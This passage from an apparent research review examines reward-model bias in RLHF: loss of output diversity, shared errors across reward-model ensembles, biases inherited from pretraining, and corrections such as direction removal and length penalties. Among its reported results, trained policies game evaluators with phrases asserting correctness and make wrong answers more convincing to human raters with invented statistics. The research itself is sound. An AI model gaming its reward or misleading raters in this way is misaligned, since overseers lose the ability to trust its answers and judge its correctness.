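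On creative writing prompts, Think's responses became less varied in meaning, falling from 0.54 to 0.20 on one measure, even as a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Turning off Think's written reasoning when it answered did not restore the lost variety.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar sequence in poems by Tülu 3 70B. Variety fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before preference training. Asking the DPO model for several poems with their probabilities, instead of a single poem, raised variety to about 30%. The model could therefore still write more varied poems than it did when asked for one at a time.

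Studies differ on whether supervised fine-tuning reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO removed it. After preference training, the answers all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues' comparison of Think and Instruct suggests that such results differ because the stage that removes most of the variety depends on the data used at each stage.

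Any variety lost during supervised fine-tuning can't be a result of optimising the new model's own reward. But the model could pick up a narrow style from older assistants through the fine-tuning data, as may have happened with sycophancy and the creature words.

### Do AI judges learn the same taste?

AI judges could also reinforce predictability. If training made a model prefer predictable text when judging, its labels would push the next policy to write even more predictably.

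Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having the checkpoints that wrote the stories act as judges. Each judged 200 pairs of stories by the other model family, and the researchers estimated how much its choice depended on predictability, with length held fixed. When asked which story was better, every trained judge had an estimated preference for the more predictable one that was less than 1 percentage point above its pretrained version's. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability, or 2.7 points for an average pair.

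The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Every judge reliably chose a story over the same words in random order when asked which text was better. When asked which was more *creative*, both pretrained models still did so, but the trained judges did not. Zephyr's supervised model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

So the models' writing became more predictable, but their preferences as judges did not detectably change. This is evidence against one feedback loop, at least in 7-billion-parameter models. We can infer little from it about typicality bias in people, because the judges were language models answering a question, not reward models trained on human votes.

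### Less variety is not always reward hacking

Training is supposed to remove mistakes, which also reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in variety remained when they compared only correct answers. It was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. In that last set, nearly all the lost variety in meaning had come from wrong answers.

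The distinction is harder to draw in creative writing, where no answer is simply correct. Both Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the pretrained model's variety on story prompts, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Each story may really have been better, even though a reader who asked for ten would find them too similar. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't measure that similarity, so users can be worse off even when every score is right.

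Narrowing does more damage when the most common answer is false. On TruthfulQA, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every Olmo 3 model less accurate than using a single answer, because the models kept repeating the misconception that each question was designed to test.

Trained models do not always vary too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four instruction-tuned models with people by measuring how similar two independent answers to the same prompt were. On survey questions, three of the four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as the human respondents. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people. Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level from both directions, which suggests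 that the narrow data in Think's training mattered more than the method.

The effect of RLHF on variety also depends on the task. Skobelev and colleagues cite experiments by Kirk and colleagues in which PPO made summaries less varied, both for the same post and across different posts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

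## Which errors do all reward models share, and where do they come from?

If drift mostly amplifies habits that ordinary answers already show, the scoring errors behind it should appear in more than one reward model. Researchers can check this with an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answers. They usually train the models on the same preference data with different random seeds, then optimise a policy against the average score. Averaging removes much of the error specific to each model but leaves the error they share, so the drift that remains probably comes from that shared error.

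### What averaging can remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging helps. Suppose J reward models each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1/J + (1 − 1/J) × ρ)

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 40% if the pairwise correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can cut the variance by more than 50%.

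Disagreement between the members of a reward model ensemble doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose every member scores padded answers 1 point too high. This error causes no disagreement, and the scores are the same ones that accurate reward models would give if padding were really worth 1 point. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot identify a shared error of this kind. Researchers need outside evidence, just as they do for a bias that all raters share.

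Evidence of shared errors can also be wrong. If researchers treat a stronger judge's scores as the true reward, each mistake by the judge looks like an opposite mistake shared by every reward model being tested. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two unrelated checks, such as a held-out judge and an exact verifier, because mistakes that only one of them makes then cancel out.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for the ideal policy. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would reach with the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. Quadrupling the number of members roughly halves the remaining difference. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

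### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the random seed in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their starting parameters and in which sample of the same web text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data, changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

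Two of the tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. In the third, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward came from a classifier that predicted whether the summary followed from the article.

At the largest size, the 25 reward models correctly predicted an average of 71.4% of held-out choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. For dialogues, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown how often the models disagreed. When two of them picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time if their pretraining seeds differed, and 57% of the time if they shared a seed.

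Eisenstein and colleagues attribute disagreements between reward models to answers that differ from the training data. Their best-of-N figures suggest that much of the disagreement existed before optimisation. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored that choice only 1.68 points above average, or 76% of the apparent gain. With best-of-2, which barely changes the policy, the share was also 76%. The absolute gap grew with N only because stronger selection magnified the same proportion of idiosyncratic error among the base model's ordinary answers.

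Reinforcement learning may be different. During PPO, the researchers regularly sampled five summaries per post from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings agreed less as training continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models had different pretraining seeds. The data-sparse explanation predicts this, but the rankings would also diverge if the five summaries became closer in quality, as may have happened in Stiennon and colleagues' accuracy test.

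Averaging five reward models improved the policies. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored best-of-N answers above the base model's. This larger model had an accuracy of 79.5% on Reddit summaries and 71.5% on dialogues.

| Reward used to pick the answer | Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | Dialogues, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
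| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds helped more than ensembles built from a single pretrained model, because reward models that share a pretrained model also share some of its errors. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not always prevent it. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from its best setting lowered the quality of Reddit summaries by about 1.4 points when the policy was trained against a single reward model, and by about 0.5 points when it was trained against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds.

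The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data, as a judge. Its judgements showed more over-optimisation, which means the larger reward model's scores had not captured some of the decline.

### The habits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent, and found five:

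- In dialogues, the share of answers in a list format rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied longer passages from the post, and the average length of the copied text doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers.

The news summaries became shorter and included fewer figures. Such summaries make few claims that could contradict the article, so every classifier rewarded them. Ensembles gave only small improvements on this task.

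The experiment on Reddit summaries supports both explanations for shared errors, systematic bias in the preference data and extrapolation beyond it. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and optimisation amplified both tendencies. But the final summaries were much longer than those in the data, so the reward models were also extrapolating. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

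The preference for lists is harder to explain. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the votes showed no clear preference for them. They also weren't rare, since at a rate of 8%, the roughly 22,000 training pairs would include about 3,500 answers with lists. Either the reward models favoured something that tends to accompany lists, or the preference came from pretraining. The five reward models may not all have shared it, since the paper reports the rise to 50% for three of them as well as for the ensemble. Averaging three biased models with two unbiased ones still leaves 60% of the bias, which can be enough for a policy to exploit.

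### An experiment in which ensembles worked

*Helping or Herding?* is more pessimistic about ensembles than Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) are in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They also trained five reward models, which differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and tested two cautious ways of combining the scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance.

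Suppose four members of an ensemble score a bad answer 1 and the fifth scores it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the mean minus half the variance is 0. If all five score the answer 6, all three methods return 6.

With best-of-N, neither cautious method over-optimised, even when N reached 12,500. A plain average did over-optimise when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty, but a small one was enough. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the policy noticeably worse.

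The experiment also provides clearer evidence that PPO exploits errors specific to individual reward models. With clean labels, the variance between the members' scores nearly tripled during training when the policy optimised their plain average. With a quarter of the labels wrong, it grew 2.5-fold under the plain average but only about 20% when the objective penalised disagreement.

Coste and colleagues' much better results are more likely due to the source of their labels than to their cautious methods. Eisenstein and colleagues tried similar methods and found that they usually did no better than a plain average. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold reward model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did, so neither experiment could detect mistakes that human raters share. Their wrong labels were also random, and random mistakes do not consistently favour any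 feature.

### Which biases do people share?

An ensemble can show that reward models share a bias, but not whether people share it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' preferences with people's for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen the feature. The model then rewrote those versions to remove it, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

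Four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama models but all trained on the same Skywork preference data, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

Some of the 39.4% disagreement comes from random errors in the human votes. If each person chose the generally preferred version 70% of the time, a majority of three would still choose the other version 22% of the time, and a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong that often. Random voting errors cannot push disagreement above 50%, so a reward model that disagrees with people more often than that must tend to score the less preferred version higher.

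The features differ a great deal:

- **Structure.** Models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, and the reward models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of pairs.
- **Sycophancy.** People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. They still disagreed on about 40% of pairs, which is unsurprising when people are evenly divided. General language models acting as judges chose flattery 75% to 85% of the time.
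- **Jargon and vagueness.** Reward models chose these versions much more often than people did and disagreed with the majority in over half of pairs.
- **Length.** Models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. The reward models' disagreement with people was substantial, though smaller than for jargon or vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, so the training data supported the reward models' preference for structure. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, a lead of only 0.18 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. That lead may arise because experts write better answers and also use more technical terms. In the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people liked it less than the training data suggested, but the reward models strongly favoured it. The reward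 models also exaggerated a slight advantage for length.

The training labels explain the reward models' preference for vagueness less well. People's votes correlated with vagueness about as much in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people chose vague answers far less often than the reward models did. The models may prefer vague answers because they touch on many topics and so resemble thorough ones.

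This is good evidence that reward models add biases of their own, although the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not those who labelled the training data, and the two groups' tastes may differ. All four reward models were also trained on the same collection of data, so some of their shared errors may be specific to that data.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model starts as a language model, and preference training does not erase everything it learned before. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. In earlier work, one developer's Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models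 had been trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom".

Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing ever. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

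To see how long such biases last, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, about 100,000 pairs were enough to reduce it substantially, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models still showed a striking difference between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved the original models' ability to generate text.

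One-word answers to such questions are probably rare in preference data, so reward models have to rely on what they learned earlier. That would also explain why more data usually narrowed the gap. Christian and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so their results don't show how much the inherited bias would change longer answers. Reward models may also keep some of their original preference for probable words, which could partly explain raters' apparent taste for predictable text.

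Comparing Llama with Gemma can reveal only biases that differ between them, not biases common to every model family. An experiment by Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, suggests that some common biases exist. They trained a policy on grade-school mathematics and used other language models as evaluators. The reward was the log probability of an evaluator answering "Yes" when asked whether the policy's answer was correct.

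With the policy's own model as the evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions began to repeat the final answer or include claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Accuracy still collapsed when the reward was averaged across four evaluators from different model families, including the policy's own, because the policy had learned wording that most of them scored highly. The reward used no preference data, so the evaluators' tendency to reward such wording must have come from their earlier training.

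Showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the training questions largely prevented the collapse. These answers are the kind of outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab's proof shows is needed. So few questions may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of "Yes". Raising that probability from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward, while an evaluator that sees the true answer and lowers it to 0.1% gives a reward of −6.9.

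### When raters are fooled

So far, human choices have been the standard for judging reward models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people can be wrong. They distinguished three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether people believe it is correct, and the automatic score used in training. If the automatic score reproduces people's mistakes about what is correct, optimising it can raise human approval without making answers more correct.

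In one study, researchers trained one policy to answer multiple-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. The question-answering policy learned either from a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or from one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward only checked whether a program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people judged programs in much the same way. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, with limits of 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program.

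| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specialised reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers people accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers people accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the policies' wrong answers became more convincing, for example by citing invented statistics or arguing more consistently for the wrong choice. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests people wrote themselves. Optimising actual correctness instead produced policies whose wrong answers misled people far less often, which points to the reward as the cause.

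*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. The reward models for the reading questions were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The policy was given a passage cut to under 500 tokens, and in roughly 86% to 88% of cases the shortened passage did not contain the information needed to answer. The policy could therefore score well with plausible arguments but could rarely learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

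Chandna and colleagues reran the general reward model experiment with the full passages, a newer Llama model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the learned reward increased. When they kept the other changes but hid the passage from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy again, accuracy no longer fell, but it hardly improved. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments.

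The original human study still shows that people accepted far more wrong answers after the policies had trained on a reward that depended little on whether answers were true. It is weaker evidence that normal RLHF, in which the reward model is given the relevant text, has the same effect. Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors in assertive answers. This supports the general concern, because reward models trained on such raters' judgements would learn to favour assertiveness even if nobody wanted it.

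The missing passage also illustrates a kind of shared error that no ensemble could remove, because every reward model given only the argument has to score it on its plausibility.

### Four sources of shared error

These experiments point to four sources of the biases that reward models have in common. Each leaves different evidence.

| Source | Clearest example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
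| Real preferences | Structured answers | People choose the feature when little else differs, even with enough time and information |
| Rater mistakes | Persuasive wrong answers | People accept the answer at first, then reject it once they can check the facts |
| Correlations the reward model exaggerates | Jargon | The feature wins slightly more often in the data, but people don't favour it when little else differs |
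| Pretraining | "Love" and "Freedom" | The bias changes with the pretrained model while the preference data stay the same |

A reward model that learns a real preference has made no error, although a policy can still overdo that preference. People may like a list in most answers but find it irritating when every answer has one. Rater mistakes are harder to detect because a reward model that learns them still predicts the raters' votes correctly.

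Similar biases can have different sources. Raters chose structured answers in the Skywork data but showed no clear preference for lists in Anthropic's dialogues, yet reward models trained on either dataset favoured such formatting. Collecting more preference data of the same kind would do little to correct biases that come from the raters' choices, but more data did reduce the influence of pretraining in most of Christian and colleagues' comparisons.

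Pretraining also makes ensembles less useful for telling the two explanations of drift apart. Where preference data are scarce, all the reward models in an ensemble may rely on the same preference inherited from pretraining. If they agree on a wrong score, the cause could therefore be either a bias in the preference data or a lack of data that left the inherited preference to determine the score.

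## What happens when one bias is corrected?

If a reward model's bias towards length makes answers longer, removing the bias should stop the growth. Correcting one specific bias therefore tests the systematic-bias explanation more directly than ensembles or importance weighting do. Ensembles remove errors that reward models don't share, and importance weighting targets gaps in the preference data. The correction also shows whether developers can remove one bias without changing anything else.

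### Reward models that now penalise length

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from OpenAssistant. The developers of the four newer models had curated their training data to remove the usual preference for long answers.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. Llama then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model would score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. The last column of the table gives the results after a correction described below.

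| Reward model | Chose short correct solution | Chose long correct solution | Chose long correct solution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The OpenAssistant model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two were about equally long, but it usually chose the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. Penalising padding is reasonable, but these models often penalised it so heavily that they scored an incorrect solution higher.

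Among answers to the same general prompt, the three Skywork models still tended to score longer ones slightly higher, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13, so the penalty on length isn't general. Only AllenAI's model tended to score longer answers lower, with a correlation of −0.06. A policy trained against one of the Skywork models could therefore write longer answers to some prompts and shorter answers to others.

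### Removing a direction

The correction works inside the reward model. The model's last layer turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its activations h. The output layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. To remove a preference about hedging, the researchers:

1. collected pairs such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12"
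2. averaged the activations of the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the direct ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction p
3. measured how far a new answer's activations extend along that direction, written p · h
4. subtracted that part, leaving h′ = h − (p · h) × p
5. scored h′ with the unchanged output layer.

If w is the list of output weights, the new score is

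w · h′ = w · h − (w · p) × (p · h)

The term w · p is the number of points the reward model gives per unit of movement along p. If it is −2 and a hedge moves an answer 3 units along p, the original model deducts 6 points for the hedge and the corrected model deducts none. The correction also removes anything else that p measures, so it works well only if p carries little other information.

Correcting the length bias reduced the accuracy gap between long and short solutions from 8–34 percentage points to 1–6. Accuracy on the short solutions hardly changed, except in the OpenAssistant model, where it fell by nearly 4 points.

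Before correction, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9 for the OpenAssistant model to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. Afterwards, the penalty was between −4 and 2 points. The corrected scores also distinguished better between useful and needless hedges, a difference that the blanket penalty on hedges had hidden. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Skywork's Llama-based model had scored the direct version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it ranked that answer above the wrong ones. After correction, it scored the direct version higher 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 34% of the time on the others.

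*One Bias After Another* also found that reward models favour options based on their position in a list. Correcting this bias was only partly successful. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the OpenAssistant model, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for the smallest Skywork model.

These results support the systematic-bias explanation for length and hedging. The directions came from ordinary questions and short, plain answers, where a bias that appeared only in strange text would not have shown up.

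Removing a whole direction can still discard useful information. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between a reward model preferring higher confidence on a question and ranking that question correctly. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's larger Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. Removing only half kept the Llama-based model's correlation at 0.35.

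### Why agreement is harder to correct

The sycophancy test added a user's suggested answer to questions whose answers each reward model otherwise ranked correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models ranked it above the correct answer 24% to 63% of the time. The correction then removed the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing.

On MMLU, the correction lowered the rate at which AllenAI's model favoured wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also lowered the rate at which the model favoured the user's correct suggestion, from 83% to 37%. On mathematics questions both rates worsened, rising from 76% to 89% for wrong suggestions and falling from 96% to 28% for correct ones.

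The direction measures agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. To penalise only agreement with false claims, a reward model has to combine two facts, that the answer agrees with the user and that the user is wrong, and subtracting one direction can't do that. A further test, which trained simple linear classifiers on the activations, fits this account. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.84 to 1 at separating long from short answers and 0.81 to 1 at separating hedged from direct ones, but only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one.

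The paper also classes reward models' preference for particular language models' writing styles as resistant to this kind of correction. The researchers measured how much more probable each of 4,800 chat answers was under one language model than under nine others. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Some of this preference could be justified if those answers were better.

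The evidence that this style bias resists correction is thin, because *One Bias After Another* reports no attempt to remove a style direction from the scores. Classifiers could detect style moderately well (0.66 to 0.85), and after one direction was removed, most did little better than chance. The results for position, which the paper classes as correctable, look similar.

### A length penalty that changed more than length

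Developers can also leave the reward model alone and charge the policy for every token. Lamparth and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which they trained with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. Skywork's Llama-based reward model supplied the score r, and the policy maximised

r − λ × tokens / 100

with the usual KL penalty. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds, for 12 runs in all.

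| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

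RLHF without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. The changes were statistically clear at λ = 8 and borderline at λ = 4. The policies were not significantly more likely to give up correct answers when challenged.

Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution" and describe it as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. The covariance rule suggests how this could happen. Subtracting the penalty changes the covariance between any feature g and the reward by

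−(λ/100) × Cov(g, tokens)

A length penalty rewards everything that tends to accompany short answers. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about ten tokens long, so at λ = 8 it lowers the score by 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for hedging.

A length penalty could also make other features more common, including one kind of sycophancy. The researchers also analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people who had asked whether they had behaved badly, and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

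Overconfidence increased in the GRPO runs mainly because accuracy fell. At λ = 8, stated confidence was 4 points higher than without the penalty, while accuracy on trivia questions was 15 points lower. The experiment doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues think it unlikely that the penalised policies declined to answer more often, which would lower accuracy, but they didn't measure this. They also didn't check whether the reward favoured confidence more strongly among the trained policy's own answers.

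The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do unexpected harm, but weaker evidence that the pressure moved to confidence in particular. Lamparth and colleagues cite another group's PPO runs in which a policy trained with a similar penalty became too cautious and refused requests it should have answered, but that group showed examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

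### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the result

Most reward model benchmarks use a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a collection can show in general whether a correction removed a bias, moved the drift to another feature or went too far, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The result also depends on what the base model tends to write, which a fixed collection of other models' answers does not show.

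Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a long answer and 1 point for a confident one, and a correction removes the point for length. Two base models each write long answers half the time and confident answers half the time. In model A, the two features are unrelated. In model B, 80% of confident answers are short and 80% of unconfident answers are long. At β = 1, the ideal policies are as follows.

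| Base model | Long answers before correction | Long answers after | Confident answers before correction | Confident answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| B | 61% | 36% | 61% | 73% |

With model A, the correction affects only length. With model B, confident answers were mostly short, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down, and removing it makes the policy more confident. A fixed test set gives the same result in both cases because the reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same. The proof uses a similar construction with four base models, where the same correction brings an improvement without side effects in one, an improvement with a side effect in another, a side effect without improvement in the third, and only a loss of quality in the last.

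Benchmarks that report only how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly also miss changes in the scale of its scores. Halving every score changes no ranking but halves β × reward in the ideal policy's weights, so the policy stays closer to the base model. In *One Bias After Another*, removing the hedging direction from one Skywork model cut the average lead of preferred answers over rejected ones on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed. A policy trained on the corrected scores with the same KL penalty would be under much weaker optimisation pressure, and might drift less for that reason alone. GRPO would cancel much of this effect because it divides scores by their standard deviation.

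Testing on the optimised policy's own answers measures the changes in true reward and in every other feature that researchers choose to track, which the fixed collection cannot provide. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these changes are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. Choosing what to measure is difficult. If they had used multiple-choice accuracy as the true reward, they would have found no harm from the length penalty. They recommend optimising at least two unrelated base models against the corrected reward, using best-of-N or a short training run, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy.

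A full training run may not be necessary. The proof relies on test answers from a source other than the base model. Wang and colleagues needed only samples from the policies about to be trained to forecast the direction of drift.

### What published corrections have shown

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases:

- Five lowered the true reward in at least one test, although for two of them this evidence comes from the reviewers' own experiments.
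- Twelve improved the policy's answers on some measure of quality but did not track enough other features to rule out side effects.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

None measured the confidence of the policy's answers. The twelve methods, which include ensembles and counterfactual data augmentation, may well have worked, since a missing test doesn't show that they failed. Some of the review's verdicts are also debatable. It counts Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO as a failure because, in one setting, its win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to 45%, but Park and colleagues had not considered that fall statistically significant.

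One of the five is the direction-removal method from *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with the review. The researchers tested it with best-of-64 on answers from Llama 3.2 1B. On general prompts, it improved the length-corrected win rate for four of the five reward models, but with AllenAI's model the corrected choices won only 46% of the time. On mathematics questions, it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of the gain came from the old OpenAssistant model. Subtracting the overall trend of reward against length instead lowered average accuracy to 61.2%.

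General-purpose methods try to correct several biases at once. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) train a reward model to score the preferred answer further above the rejected one when the two are alike in features such as length and tone. They also penalise any correlation between the scores and those features within each training batch. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar preference data and policies that depend less on the targeted features. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the tests don't measure whether drift moved to features the method doesn't target. Each batch also mixes answers to different prompts, so the method could miss a bias among answers to the same prompt, as the pooled length correction did.

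*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader success with a method that the review doesn't cover. The method subtracts directions from the output weights w instead of the activations, which changes the score in the same way. For each new dataset, it estimates which features most influence the scores and corrects for those, without using data on which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three test sets.

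The 8.3-point gain is on RM-Bench-Hard, where the worse answer is always longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that penalised long, formatted answers would also score well there, so this test can't detect overcorrection.

Liu and colleagues also tested the answers that policies generated. They used best-of-N and GRPO with two policy models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and compared the original and corrected versions of one Mistral-based reward model. Answers were less verbose and sycophantic with the corrected version, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated their quality about the same.

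This experiment comes close to the test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, and it suggests that a correction can reduce the targeted drift without obvious harm. However, it covers only one of the five reward models, and the method is designed to correct both verbosity and sycophancy, so the experiment provides little information about side effects on other features. A general quality rating could also miss a loss of factual accuracy, as the multiple-choice test did in the length-penalty experiment.

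## Is reward hacking a failure to generalise in the tail?

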